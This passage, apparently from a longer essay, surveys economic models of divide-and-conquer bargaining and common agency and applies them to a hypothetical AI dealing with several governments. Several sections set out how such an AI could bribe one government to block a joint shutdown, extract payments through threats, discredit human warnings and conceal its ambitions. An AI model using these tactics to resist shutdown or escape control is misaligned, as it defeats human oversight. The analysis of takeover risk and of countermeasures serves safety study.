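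If the agent starts with A, it has to pay A 3 so that A will sign even if B refuses. Once A has signed, B can prevent only the last unit of harm by refusing, so it accepts 2, for a total of 5. Starting with B would cost 7, with 6 going to B and 1 to A. The agent therefore starts with A, which receives 3 and suffers harm it values at 4. B, the government with more to lose, receives only 2 and suffers harm it values at 8.

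This order doesn't depend on how much each party's permission contributes to the harm. In Chan's model of networks, where a party benefits only from the parties it is linked to, the order depends on how much each party values its links relative to its importance to the others. Having many links does not in itself earn a party better terms, contrary to a common view.

Earlier models of this kind assumed that the parties would always end up in the outcome worst for the agent. Chan proves that his ranking remains optimal under many assumptions that are less pessimistic, so an agent using the ranking would not have to predict exactly how suspicious or disorganised the parties were.

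### Numbers and timing

In Che and Spier's model of one defendant and many plaintiffs, the plaintiffs who go to trial share its fixed cost, so each one who settles leaves the others with more to pay. Suppose the plaintiffs' claims add up to 100 and a trial costs them 40. Together they could get 60, however many of them there are.

With two plaintiffs, each has a claim of 50, and they would split the trial cost of 40 if both went to trial. The defendant offers one plaintiff 30, which is what that plaintiff would get after costs if both went to trial, and the plaintiff accepts. The other would now have to pay the full 40 and be left with 10, so the defendant offers 10. The two get 40 in total instead of 60. In general, the defendant ranks *N* plaintiffs and offers plaintiff *i* the amount 100/*N* − 40/*i*, or nothing if that is negative.

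| Number of plaintiffs | Total they receive | Plaintiffs who receive nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 60 | 0 |
| **2** | 40 | 0 |
| **3** | 33 | 1 |
| **10** | 26 | 4 |
| **Very many** | 23 | about 40% |

These figures assume that the defendant makes all its offers at once. With three or more plaintiffs in this example, no plaintiff could profit from going to trial alone. If the defendant then approaches them in turn, they all get nothing. The first plaintiff knows that the later ones will settle, which would leave it alone in court, so it settles for nothing. The second and third are in the same position. The plaintiffs do no better if they make the demands. The defendant can accept all but one demand and leave the last plaintiff without a viable case, so the plaintiffs undercut one another until they are asking for nothing.

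The three governments also do better if the agent has to approach them all at once. If they see all the offers and can agree on how to respond, the agent has to pay two of them just over 10 each. It cannot afford this when *V* is 12, but it can when *V* is 25, and the governments' net loss is then about 10 instead of 30. The agent has to actually offer the 20 when it approaches them together, whereas in a sequence it only has to let A see that it would pay.

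Approaching parties in turn gives the agent this advantage only if they know what happened before their turn. Rasmusen and colleagues point out that customers who know neither their place in the queue nor the earlier answers are in the same position as customers who all decide at once. *Naked exclusion in the lab* reports that in laboratory experiments, approaching buyers in turn excluded rivals more often but cost the seller far more than the theory predicts.

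Making offers in sequence can also work against the single agent if one party is indispensable. In Chen and Zápal's *Naked Exclusion with Heterogeneous Buyers* (2022), a seller faces customers of different sizes. Suppose one has size 3 and two have size 1, and the seller needs signatures from customers with a combined size of at least 3 to keep a rival out, so it must sign the large one. A monopoly earns the seller 8 per unit of size and costs the customers 10 per unit. If the seller makes all its offers at once, it pays the large customer 30, earns 40 from the whole market and keeps the rival out.

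If the seller visits the small customers first, they sign for nothing. Each knows that if it refused, the seller would gain enough from a full monopoly to make buying the large customer's consent worthwhile. But once both have signed, the seller has already secured 16 from them, and paying the large customer 30 would earn it only 24 more. So it stops there, and the rival enters. The large customer gets the competitive price, while the small ones remain bound to the seller.

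A great power whose consent an AI needed would be in a similar position to the large customer. It could insist on full compensation and might avoid the loss altogether. Smaller countries could still give away their permissions one by one, even if the AI never got everything it wanted.

The best order can also depend on bargaining skill. *Sequencing bilateral negotiations with externalities* finds that when deals harm the other party, the single agent does best to start with the tougher bargainer. The agent can expect to keep most of the gains from the later deal with the weaker bargainer, which gives it a good fallback in the first negotiation. The model assumes that a deal affects the other party only if that party also has a deal, so it is a better guide to ordinary trade than to the three governments.

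### Secret offers

An AI might well prefer to negotiate in secret, but secrecy can ruin a plan that depends on generous payments. In the simultaneous case with *V* at 25, the agent plans to pay A and B just over 10 each and C nothing. If the parties can't see each other's offers, the agent could drop B and offer 1 to C instead. C expects A and B to sign whatever C does, so it accepts. The agent then gets its two permissions for about 11 instead of 20. It would always be tempted to do this, so the original plan is not stable.

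Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2015), in *Naked Exclusion with Private Offers*, prove that divide and conquer fails in this way under two common assumptions about what a customer thinks when it receives an unexpected offer. With "passive" beliefs, the customer still thinks that the other customers received the offers it expected. With "wary" beliefs, it thinks that the seller has chosen the other offers to maximise the seller's profit given this one. Their later paper, *Private contracting with externalities* (2017), extends the result for passive beliefs to settlement negotiations, labour relations and the adoption of new technology.

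The strategy can still work if customers have "symmetric" beliefs, meaning that anyone who gets a poor offer assumes everyone got the same one. Such a customer expects the others to refuse and therefore refuses too, so the seller has to pay what it planned. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer consider these beliefs unrealistic. In *Testing Passive Versus Symmetric Beliefs in Contracting with Externalities*, Zhang (2021) develops a statistical test of whether passive or symmetric beliefs better fit a set of contracts.

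However, secrecy does not stop the cheapest form of exclusion. If all the customers expect the others to sign, they all sign without being paid, so the seller has no payments to cut. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer find that this outcome is possible whatever customers infer from unexpected offers. Secrecy may even make it more likely. Rasmusen and colleagues think exclusion is unlikely when customers can easily talk to one another, and they suggest that a seller might prevent such talk with offers that expire quickly.

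Secret offers are more dangerous for the three governments than for these customers. A customer that signs alone has to pay the monopoly price while everyone else buys from the rival, so it wants compensation even if it thinks nobody else will sign. A government loses nothing by being the only one to give permission, so if A and B each believe the agent has approached no one else, each will sign for a token payment. The agent then gets its two permissions for almost nothing, even when *V* is only 12. A more suspicious government would ask why anyone would pay for a permission that was useless on its own.

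Making offers public can therefore hurt or help the parties. When an offer is public and binding, the parties can believe that the agent will pay some of them in full, which persuades the rest to give in. Segal finds that in exclusive dealing, the total surplus is higher when the seller cannot commit publicly, and suggests that the law could restrict such commitments. But public offers also let the parties see that others are receiving offers, and this seems to matter more for three governments that can discuss their answers. When all the offers are simultaneous and public, the agent fails if *V* is 12 and has to pay about 20 if *V* is 25.

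Secrecy is a handicap for an agent selling an advantage over others. In Segal's example, a manufacturer supplies two competing firms at no cost to itself. The price consumers pay is 1 minus the total quantity the firms sell. The manufacturer could earn 0.25 by supplying each firm with 0.25 units and taking all the revenue. But once the first firm has paid, the manufacturer and the second firm would do better to secretly agree on 0.375 units, at the first firm's expense. The first firm foresees this and pays less. Each firm ends up with a third of a unit, and the manufacturer earns about 0.22. An AI that secretly offered several governments a military lead over their neighbours would have the same trouble getting a good price.

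An agent that can commit itself may gain from a more limited kind of secrecy. In the model by Halac and colleagues, the employer tells workers their own bonuses and their odds of holding each place in a ranking, but not their actual places in it. The two workers whose effort costs them 6 are each equally likely to be first or second, so each expects effort to raise the chance of success by 40 percentage points, the average of 20 and 60. A bonus of just over 15 is then enough to make effort worthwhile. The two bonuses come to about 30, compared with about 40 when everything is public.

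The two workers also get the same bonus, so a party that compared its offer with another's would see no sign of discrimination. But the workers have to trust the odds they are given, so an AI that nobody believed would find it hard to arrange such a scheme.

Shulman's AI would probably make some of its secret offers one after another. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer do not solve that case, because it is hard to say what a party could sensibly believe about offers it hasn't seen.

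### Conditions the models share

In every model where refusing is worth less once others have signed, the single agent can use one party's signature against the rest. Bloch and Gomes reach a similar conclusion in *Contracting with externalities and outside options*, where the parties can also form coalitions. In their model, the outcome may be inefficient if outside options depend on what others do, and is otherwise efficient unless the parties fail to coordinate.

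The agent must also be able to do without some of the parties. If it needs everyone's consent, each party can block it and will want full compensation. An AI that needs the consent of any two of three governments, or any five of fifty, can easily turn to others if one refuses, but an AI that needs a particular country's chip factories has much less choice.

The parties must also be unable to bind themselves to one another. Talking alone does not protect them. Che and Spier's plaintiffs can choose whichever response to the simultaneous offers suits them best, as long as no group of them would want to break away, but they still lose because the plaintiff with the generous offer has no reason to turn it down. They would need a stronger arrangement, such as payments to one another or a rule that either all of them settle or none do.

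The agent mainly needs to be able to make final offers, and the parties need to believe it can pay. Rasmusen and colleagues note that if their seller could not make take-it-or-leave-it offers in sequence, the customers whose signatures it needed might demand the whole monopoly profit. When *V* is 12, A could hold out for nearly 12 instead of 10. When *V* is 25, haggling would not help A much, because the agent could buy the other two parties' consent instead.

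Most of the models also assume that everyone knows what everyone else stands to gain and lose. The agent can do without some of this knowledge. Che and Spier show that even when the defendant doesn't know how large two plaintiffs' claims are, it still divides them and pays less than it would if they acted together. The parties may depend more on good information. In the three-government example, A will hold out for full compensation only if it knows that *V* is 12 and not 25, so an agent with little to spend would want A to think the agent had plenty.

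## Models of rivals bidding for the agent's help

In the models so far, the single agent pays the parties for their consent. An AI could also collect payments from rival governments if it has something they want for themselves or want to keep from each other.

Economists call this kind of situation common agency. Bernheim and Whinston (1986), in *Common Agency*, define it as one where an agent's action affects several parties who disagree about what the agent should do. Sometimes the parties choose the agent, as when several manufacturers sell through the same broker. In other cases the agent already has the power to decide, like a firm that chooses how much to pollute while several levels of government tax it. An AI hired by several governments would be like the broker, and an AI outside anyone's control would be like the firm.

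### What competition gives the agent

Suppose an AI can run one research programme for either of two governments. The results are worth 10 to the government that gets them, and the other is no worse off. If only one government is interested and it can name the price, it offers a token payment and keeps almost 10. If both are interested, they outbid each other until the price reaches 10. The AI does the same work in both cases, but a second bidder gives it the whole gain. The two governments could keep almost all of the 10 by bidding as one buyer and sharing the results.

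Bidders can usually bid for more than one thing. In Bernheim and Whinston's *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence* (1986), each bidder names a price for every action the agent might take, and the agent picks the action that pays best. The paper's example has two items and two bidders.

| | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| **Item 1** | 6 | 5 |
| **Item 2** | 5 | 6 |
| **Both items** | 8 | 7 |

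The best division gives item 1 to A and item 2 to B, for a total value of 12. A joint buyer could get both items for next to nothing and keep the 12. Boone (2018), in *Industrial Organization Theory*, gives a quick argument for why separate bidders cannot. The agent and B could leave A out and give B both items, which are worth 7 to B, so together they must get at least 7 of the 12, and A can keep at most 5. The agent and A could get 8 without B, so B can keep at most 4. The remaining 3 goes to the agent.

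To get the agent's payment in this example, add up what each bidder's favourite outcome is worth to that bidder, then subtract the total value of the outcome the agent picks (8 + 7 − 12 = 3). The payment therefore rises with the conflict between the bidders. For the research programme it is 10 + 10 − 10 = 10, which is the entire value of the outcome the agent picks.

A bidder who becomes more ambitious mostly hurts the other bidder. If both items together were worth 10 to A instead of 8, the items would be divided the same way and A's payoff would still be 5. But B's payoff would fall from 4 to 2, and the agent's would rise from 3 to 5.

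These figures assume that the bidders' offers reflect how much they value each outcome. If both bid 7 for the pair of items and nothing for a single item, neither can gain by changing only its own bid. One gets both items and the agent gets 7. An AI would therefore profit if governments came to see its help as a single prize that only one of them could win. Bernheim and Whinston prove that bidders who can talk to each other should avoid this outcome, even if they cannot make binding agreements. However, talking does not reduce the agent's payment below 3.

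*Common Agency and Coordination* (Dixit, Grossman and Helpman, 1997) applies the theory to lobbies that pay a government for cash transfers. A single lobby that can make a final offer keeps the whole gain from the deal, but with two or more lobbies, the government takes all of it. If one lobby stops paying, the government can give that lobby's transfer to another, which returns it as a larger contribution. The government loses nothing by dropping a lobby, so the lobbies believe it would do so even without an explicit threat. They end up worse off than if nobody had lobbied, but if they all stopped, each would want to start again.

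The lobbies do better when the government has only inefficient tools, such as production subsidies. Raising one industry's subsidy to replace another's contributions causes more and more waste, so each lobby has some bargaining power. Dixit and colleagues suggest that lobbies might support a constitutional rule that limits the government to such tools. An AI's help would probably be more like cash, because software can move from one government's projects to another's almost immediately. Help that depends on a particular factory or laboratory would be harder to redirect.

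Real bargaining with an AI would be more complicated than these examples. Lefebvre and Martimort (2023) study lobbies that can reward a policymaker but not charge them, and that cannot see the policymaker's effort. The lobbies have to leave the policymaker some extra profit to get any effort, and the outcome is inefficient. An AI's effort would be at least as hard to observe. *Decomposing Common Agency* (Feng 2026) develops a general method for finding the parties' best offers when they don't know the agent's preferences. The method works best if each party cares only about its own deal. If the parties also care about what their rivals get, as hostile governments would, it needs strong assumptions about how the agent would respond to unexpected offers.

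### Charging for not supplying a rival

Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996), in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, analyse sales that hurt the buyers' rivals. They show that a seller can keep the item and charge the rivals for not selling it.

Suppose only one of two states can have a certain technology. It is worth 6 to the state that has it and means a loss of 10 for the other. The agent asks each state to take part in a scheme. If both take part, each pays just under 10 and neither gets the technology. If only one takes part, it can buy the technology for just under 6. If both refuse, nothing happens. The table shows how a state fares.

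| | The other takes part | The other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Take part** | just over −10 | just over 0 |
| **Refuse** | −10 | 0 |

Each state does slightly better by taking part, whatever the other does. Both therefore pay, and the agent collects almost 20 without supplying either of them. This is a prisoner's dilemma, since both states would have been much better off if both had refused.

Selling the technology to one state would bring in 16 at most. The buyer would pay 6 for the benefit and another 10 to keep the technology out of its rival's hands, while the rival would pay nothing. Jehiel and colleagues find that, apart from rounding, the most a seller can earn is

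Σ *w*ᵢ + max{0, maxᵢ (*π*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ)}

*w*ᵢ is the most that party *i* could lose if a rival got the technology, *π*ᵢ is what the technology is worth to party *i*, and *h*ᵢ is the total harm to the others if *i* gets it. In the example, the first term is 20. A sale would add 6 − 10 = −4, so the agent does better by not selling.

The first term grows with each additional party that stands to lose from the sale. Ten states that each stood to lose 10 would together pay almost 100 to stop the sale of a technology worth 6 to its owner. The agent can also choose a different threat for each party. If a state would lose 10 from a sale to its neighbour and 3 from a sale to a distant country, the agent threatens to supply the neighbour. A superintelligent system that was good at judging what each government feared most would be well placed to choose these threats.

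The agent would not need to know exactly what every government stood to gain. In another of the paper's examples, each of two buyers knows how much it values the good and how much it would harm the other by owning it, but nobody else does. These values and harms are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The seller can earn about 1.11 on average, compared with 0.42 if the good harmed nobody. A buyer with no chance of getting the good still pays 0.375. The seller sells only if at least one buyer values the good at more than 0.75, so 56% of the time it collects this payment from both buyers and keeps the good. But because it sets its terms without knowing the actual harm, it sometimes sells when the harm is greater than the benefit.

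Ukraine's nuclear arsenal inspired the paper. After the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had 176 intercontinental missiles on its soil. The United States and Russia had no use for them but feared they would spread. Ukraine agreed to give up its nuclear weapons, and in 1994 it received $350 million in American economic aid, $350 million for dismantling and another $200 million from President Clinton. Russia is thought to have cancelled about $900 million of Ukrainian debt. The payments fit the model, but Ukraine also had its own reason to disarm, since by one estimate a working arsenal would have cost it more than $5 billion a year.

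### Whether the states would believe the agent

The scheme depends on both the agent's threat to supply the rival of any state that refuses to pay and its promise to supply nobody if both states pay.

The threat is fairly easy to believe, because the rival would pay almost 6 for the technology and the agent would gain from selling it. But after a refusal, the agent might earn more by going back to the same state with a better offer, so a state might refuse once to see what happens. Jehiel and colleagues accept that carrying out such threats may not be in the seller's interest, and they write that the gains of a seller who cannot commit depend on how the renegotiation works. An AI might also be afraid to arm a state that could then attack its data centres.

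The promise is harder to believe, because the agent could still sell the technology to one state after both have paid. Ukraine could dismantle its missiles, but an AI would struggle to prove that it had deleted every copy of a weapon design. Suppose each state thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival will get the technology even if both pay. Paying is then worth only 8 to each, and the agent collects 16, no more than it could get by selling to one of them. If the states trust the agent any less, it earns more by selling to one of them.

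Instalments would make the promise more believable. Suppose each state pays 1 a year instead of 10 at once, and the agent values a payment next year at 90% of a payment today. The series is worth 10 per state. Just after the agent collects this year's payments, the remaining payments from the two states are worth 18 to it, so it would lose by selling the technology for 16. An agent that expected a stronger system to overtake it soon would value later payments less and might sell.

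However, governments cannot count on distrust to protect them. Jehiel and colleagues assume that only one buyer can have the good, but an AI could give the same software or design to both states. Suppose that having the technology is still worth 6 to a state, that a state still loses 10 if its rival has it, and that these effects add up if both have it. Each state gains 6 by buying, whatever the other does, so the agent can charge each almost 6.

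| What the agent does | It collects | Each state loses | What the states must believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Supplies neither** | almost 20 | almost 10 | the threat and the promise |
| **Supplies only one** | almost 16 | almost 10 | that it won't supply the other later |
| **Supplies both** | almost 12 | almost 10 | only that the technology works |

An agent that nobody trusts earns 12 instead of 20, but the states lose just as much. Shulman's AI could do this kind of damage without making promises, because it immediately gives governments something whose benefits they can check.

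### Agreements between the rivals

If the two states acted as one, they would have much less to lose. The state that gets the technology gains 6 and the other loses 10, so together they lose only 4. They would refuse it even if it were free, and if the agent could force it on one of them, they would pay at most 4 to prevent that.

Agreeing to refuse would not be enough, because a state that broke the agreement would gain up to 6. But the states could make a binding agreement that whoever accepts the technology must pay the other 10. A state that accepted would then lose at least 4, so neither would accept, and the threat to supply the rival would be empty. Jehiel and colleagues think the United States and Russia could easily have worked together over Ukraine, but find it harder to imagine the United States credibly paying potential buyers in the Middle East not to buy.

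Jehiel and Moldovanu (1996), in *Strategic Nonparticipation*, show how agreements of this kind can break down if the parties remain free to make new ones. Suppose states A and B both refuse the technology, and no one pays anyone. The agent offers it to A for 3, which leaves A with a gain of 3. To avoid losing 10, B pays the agent 5 not to sell. But B could save money by instead paying A 4 to refuse the technology, which A prefers to getting nothing. The agent then offers A the technology for 1, which leaves A with 5, and B has to start paying again. Some pair can always do better by breaking the current agreement, and the agent is often one of the two. The only exception is when one buyer values the good so highly that the harm to the others hardly matters.

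A lasting agreement must therefore stop the states from making separate deals with the agent later. Bernheim and Whinston reach a similar conclusion about a different problem, in which the parties cannot see what the agent does. The parties can reach the outcome they would choose together by making their offers to an intermediary, who then deals with the agent, but only if they cannot also approach the agent directly. If they can, payments they make to one another beforehand have no effect.

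Sometimes a state can protect itself by publicly leaving the bidding. Suppose two great powers and a smaller state each value a technology at 6, and only one of them can have it. Each great power would lose 10 if the other got it but only 2 if the smaller state did. The smaller state would lose 4 if either great power got it. If the great powers bid against each other, the price can reach 16, and both end up 10 worse off. If one withdraws, the other is willing to pay only 8, because it would lose only 2 if the smaller state outbid it. The smaller state is willing to pay up to 10, so it wins, and each great power loses only 2.

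The withdrawal has to be believable, since a great power that might return to the bidding would frighten the other as much as before. Jehiel and Moldovanu give the example of the French food company BSN, which was competing with Italy's Agnelli group for the mineral water company Perrier. BSN feared the Agnellis more than it feared Nestlé, so it sold its Perrier shares to Nestlé and left the contest. A government might make its own withdrawal believable by passing a law against buying a particular technology from an AI.

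Staying out can also allow a sale that both great powers fear. If only a third state wants the technology, each great power would like the other to pay to keep it off the market, and if both wait, the third state gets it.

### When bidding is harmless

Bidding does no harm if the parties want the agent to do the same thing. Suppose two governments each value a vaccine at 10, and both can use it once the AI has developed it. The menu auction formula gives the agent 10 + 10 − 20 = 0. In practice an AI could still ask for payment, but it could not use one government's offer to drive up the other's.

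The governments competing for the research programme do worse than this, because the AI gets the whole gain. But neither government is worse off than if the AI had offered nothing, so although they have made a poor bargain, the AI has not exploited them.

Governments actually lose when one's deal harms another, even if the harm is small. If a rival's having the technology harms a state by 2 instead of 10, the agent does best to sell it to one of the two states for almost 8. The buyer gains 6 from the technology but pays almost 8, so it ends up about 2 worse off, and its rival loses 2 because the buyer has the technology. In the model of Jehiel and colleagues, an agent that can commit leaves each party worse off by almost exactly the greatest harm that party fears from a rival's purchase.

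## Models of punishing those who organise resistance

In the models so far, the single agent wants permission or payment, and the parties can refuse. An agent that already holds power over them can keep exploiting them unless they act together to remove it, and it may be able to prevent that without spending anything.

### A ruler and two groups

Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier (2003), in *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule*, wanted to explain how some rulers rob a country for decades with hardly any supporters. In their model, a ruler taxes two groups of producers, A and B, and can treat them differently. He falls only if both groups agree to remove him, and they then set up a permanent democracy without taxes. Each period goes as follows:

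1. The ruler announces each group's taxes and any payments to it.
2. Either group may propose removing him. If neither does, his policy takes effect.
3. If one group makes the proposal, the ruler replies with a new policy, on which he can spend everything he has that period.
4. The other group decides whether to join. If it does, the ruler falls. If it doesn't, the new policy takes effect for one period, and then the ruler goes back to the old one.

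Suppose each group gets 4 a period if nobody taxes it. Under a 50% tax, which brings in the most revenue, a group works less, gets 1 and pays the ruler 2. The ruler also receives 2 a period in foreign aid, which would stop if he fell. Both groups value a gain next period half as much as the same gain now, so 4 a period forever is worth 8 to them.

If the ruler taxes both groups at 50% and A proposes removing him, B gets 8 by joining. But the ruler can offer to drop B's tax this period and give B the 2 he takes from A and the 2 in aid. B would then get 8 immediately. He will tax B at 50% again from the next period, and B's future income of 1 a period is worth another 1 today. His offer is therefore worth up to 9, so B stays loyal. A can predict this, so it never proposes removing him. Each group keeps getting 1 a period, worth 2 including future income, when it could have had 8. The ruler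 collects 6 a period and never pays the bribe.

To survive at this tax rate, he must be able to satisfy the following condition for each group:

*y* + *r* + *Z* + *F* + *βt*/(1 − *β*) ≥ (*y* + *Z*/2)/(1 − *β*)

The left side is the most a group can get by standing by the ruler, and the right side is what it gets by helping to remove him. *y* is what the group gets per period without taxes, *t* is what it gets under the ruler's usual taxes, and *r* is the most he can take from the other group. *F* is foreign aid, and *β* is the value of a gain next period relative to the same gain now. *Z* is revenue from natural resources, which the groups would share equally in a democracy. In the example, *Z* is zero.

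A visitor to this country would see both groups paying the same tax, with no bribes, favouritism or opposition. Similarly, if governments living with a powerful AI never tried to restrain it, and inspectors found no improper payments, that would be weak evidence that it wasn't dividing them. Inspectors would learn more by finding out what the AI could offer one government at short notice.

The ruler in the example cannot punish A for a challenge, because he already taxes it as heavily as he can. He could punish A only if he were weaker. Without foreign aid, his offer to B would be worth at most 7, so he would have to make life under his rule more attractive by cutting both groups' taxes to about 29%. Each group would be left with 2 a period, and he would collect about 1.7 from each. If A challenged him, he could then raise its tax back to 50% and halve what it gets that period.

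### Aid, patience and inequality

Foreign aid always helps the ruler in this model, because he can use it for bribes and the groups would lose it if they removed him. Patient groups are harder to bribe, because the bribe comes at once and most of the benefits of democracy come later. The table shows how much aid he needs in the example to keep taxing both groups at 50%.

| Value of a gain next period, relative to now | Aid needed per period |
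|---|---|
| **0.4** | 0 |
| **0.5** | 1 |
| **0.6** | 2.5 |
| **0.8** | 10 |

Acemoglu and colleagues point out that a period in their model lasts as long as the ruler's counteroffer binds him, which can be more than a year. B might therefore value the next period at half of this one, even though few people discount a single year that heavily. If the ruler could bind himself for ten years, B would compare ten good years with a democracy whose extra benefits began only after that, and would be much easier to bribe.

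Revenue from copper or oil can help or hurt the ruler. He can give all of it to one group now, whereas a democracy would give that group half of it every period. The revenue therefore helps him if the groups value income next period at less than half of the same income now, and hurts him if they value it at more. Acemoglu and colleagues think it is more realistic that the revenue helps him, since regimes of this kind have often arisen in countries rich in resources.

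Governments would have less to gain from shutting down an AI if they could not get its medicines or software afterwards. In this respect, the AI's help would be more like foreign aid, while its data centres would be more like copper, because governments could still use them after a shutdown.

Inequality between the groups makes the ruler's position harder. (The paper's abstract states the opposite, but its propositions clearly support this.) Suppose without taxes A would get 6 and B would get 2, instead of 4 each. Removing the ruler is then worth 12 to A. The ruler can offer A at most 10.5, partly because B has so little for him to take, so he has to cut A's tax to about 29%, though he can still tax B at 50%. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that cattle owners in Botswana and sugar planters in Mauritius were strong enough to restrain their rulers in this way.

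However, the result depends on the order of moves. The ruler has difficulty when B makes the proposal and he has to win over A. Acemoglu and colleagues note that if he could wait until both groups had agreed and then approach either one, he would choose the one that was easier to bribe, and inequality might help him. In the example, removing him is worth only 4 to B, and he could offer B 5.5 even without aid. He could then tax both groups at 50%. They consider this order less plausible for a ruler, but it seems quite plausible for an AI that can contact any government at any time. A strong government would then get little protection from an alliance that needed a weak government's support.

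### Mobutu and his officials

Mobutu Sese Seko ruled Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, from 1965 to 1997. In the 1970s, 15 to 20% of the state's operating budget went directly to him. Income per person in 1992 was less than half what it had been in 1960.

Unlike the ruler in the model, Mobutu often carried out his threats. During his first decade, 29 of the country's 212 leaders went straight from office to prison, and he dismissed another 26 for disloyalty or dishonesty. Acemoglu and colleagues suspect that their ruler would also have to punish people occasionally if the model included some uncertainty.

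Under Mobutu, a fall from favour was often temporary. *On Dictatorships* (Debs, 2007) describes the career of Nguza Karl-i-Bond, who was foreign minister when Mobutu had him arrested in 1977. A court condemned him to death for treason, but Mobutu released him the next year, and by 1980 he was prime minister. He then fled and denounced the regime abroad, but returned to serve as ambassador to the United States and later as prime minister again. Officials with such prospects had a reason to stay on good terms with Mobutu even after he had jailed them.

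Debs also shows that a ruler can discredit the people best placed to organise a revolt by treating them badly. In one of his models, an official knows whether he would rule better than the current ruler and can call on the population to revolt. If the ruler treats officials well, an incompetent official would rather keep his post, so people can believe a call to revolt. If the ruler treats them badly enough, even an incompetent official wants a revolt, so people learn nothing from the call. An AI could similarly make warnings from the humans who worked with it less credible by giving all of them a grievance.

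Zaire fits the model fairly well. It was poor, had vast mineral wealth and received a lot of foreign aid, and none of its roughly 200 ethnic groups was strong enough to offset Mobutu's power. But Acemoglu and colleagues chose the case to illustrate their argument, so it is a weak test of the model. Their other example, Rafael Trujillo, controlled the Dominican Republic for 31 years without great mineral wealth or much aid.

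### Sharing the proceeds

A ruler can also pay the bribe openly, by robbing one group and sharing the proceeds with another. Weingast (1997) models this in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, which treats the defence of citizens' rights as a coordination problem among citizens whose positions differ.

Suppose two groups have 8 each. A group that resists loses 1, and resistance undoes a theft only if both groups resist. If the ruler takes 3 from each, the groups are in a stag hunt. A group ends up with 7 if both resist, 5 if it gives in and 4 if it resists alone, so it does better to resist if it thinks the other is more than one-third likely to resist. But if the ruler takes 3 from A and gives 1 of it to B, the groups end up with these amounts, with A's first:

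| | B resists | B gives in |
|---|---|---|
| **A resists** | 7, 7 | 4, 9 |
| **A gives in** | 5, 8 | 5, 9 |

B does better by giving in, whatever A does. A knows this and gives in too. The ruler keeps only 2 instead of the 6 he could have taken from both groups, but he no longer has to worry about joint resistance.

If the game is repeated, B may have a reason to help A. Suppose the ruler stops stealing if both groups resist, but if B stands aside, he robs one group at random in every later round and gives 1 to the other. B gives up 2 by resisting now, but can expect 8 a round instead of 7 afterwards. It should therefore help if it expects more than two further rounds on average. A group that is sure it will always be the ruler's favourite has no such reason.

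Weingast concludes that limits on rulers are stable only if respecting them is in the rulers' own interest. In this example, that requires each group to treat the ruler's theft from the other as a reason to resist. Experimenters have since had people play versions of this game.

### Bribes, penalties and silence

Each tactic that Posner and colleagues list works better or worse depending on why the parties are cooperating. In a stag hunt, players cooperate because they trust each other to join the hunt, while in a repeated prisoner's dilemma they cooperate because a player who betrayed the other would lose the other's cooperation later.

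The table shows what it takes to make cooperation break down, using the payoffs from the start and a 60% chance of another round.

| Tactic | Stag hunt | Repeated prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| **Sabotaging communication** | a hunter becomes less than 75% sure of the other | fewer than two-thirds of betrayals come to light |
| **Bribing those who don't cooperate** | more than 1 per hunter | more than 0.5 per player, paid once |
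| **Penalising those who cooperate** | more than 1 per hunter | more than 0.2 per player in each round |

These bribes and penalties would work even on parties who fully trusted each other. In a stag hunt, though, spreading doubt is likely to take fewer resources, because hunters want to cooperate only while they trust each other, and once they stop they will go after hares without a bribe.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, stopping the players from talking does little harm as long as each can see what the other has done. Hiding their betrayals is more effective, which is one reason secret side deals are dangerous. The size of the bribe needed depends heavily on how long the players expect to go on meeting. A single bribe would have to be more than 0.5 if the chance of another round were 60%, but more than 8 if it were 90%. An AI would therefore have to offer large bribes to old allies who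 expected to need each other for decades, unless it could first convince them that their alliance was about to end.

### Infighting among people harmed by AI

Park and Tegmark (2023) made an early attempt to apply such reasoning to AI in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*. They consider a movement of people who want to stop AI from replacing human workers, and an opposing movement that wants to deploy it without restrictions. The opposing movement consists of humans and companies, so the model does not cover an AI that bargains for itself. Park and Tegmark are mainly concerned that people who have already lost work to AI, such as some artists, need help from people whose jobs still look safe.

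The two movements fight a series of battles, and a divided movement brings only part of its strength to each. Against united opponents twice as strong, the workers' movement wins 33% of the time if united and 24% if split in two, by Park and Tegmark's formula. Uniting requires every member to give something up, and any member can veto it. A member will agree only if victory would be worth at least 10.5 times what they give up.

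Members who misjudge their opponents' strength are less willing to make sacrifices for unity. If they think the opponents are ten times as strong, they expect unity to raise their chance of winning only from 5% to 9%, so victory would have to be worth about 24 times what they give up to justify uniting. If they think the opponents are half as strong, they expect to win two-thirds of the time either way and see no point in uniting. Park and Tegmark call the first attitude defeatism and the second complacency. Members may also refuse because they are short-sighted, underestimate what they stand to lose, or expect to benefit if the other side wins.

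A persuasive AI might therefore be able to break up a coalition just by telling some members that resistance is hopeless and others that it is unnecessary. Park and Tegmark quote AI executives whose statements could have such effects, though they accept that the quotations don't prove the executives intend to divide people. Their veto rule probably makes unity look harder than it is, since many coalitions can act without a few reluctant members.

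### From a ruler to an AI

Several of the ruler's advantages would carry over to an AI. If copies of it were running in many countries, every host would have to help shut it down, so the AI would need to win over only one of them. It could offer different governments different terms. It could also reply to a proposal for a joint shutdown within minutes, while governments might take weeks to agree on one. Speed matters because the ruler in the model survives only by making his counteroffer before the second group decides. Governments that could prepare in secret and act at the same time would leave the AI no time to make a counteroffer.

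The power to tax in these models may not carry over to an AI. An AI without police or soldiers could not take anything from one government to give to another, so it would have to offer its own products as bribes. It also might not be able to commit to a counteroffer, even for one period, so it might have to hand over the bribe in advance.

The groups in the model also know how bad the ruler's future taxes will be. An AI that was growing stronger might take far more later. In the first example, the ruler needs aid of at least 1 to keep B loyal. If B expected to get nothing after this period, instead of 1 a period, the ruler would need 2. If B expected to lose 10 a period, the ruler would need 12. So an AI would have a strong reason to seem content with little.

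Human rulers need officials, who may try to replace them, and Mobutu kept dismissing his to prevent this. An AI could give many of those jobs to copies of itself, which it would not have to keep dismissing as long as they shared its goals.

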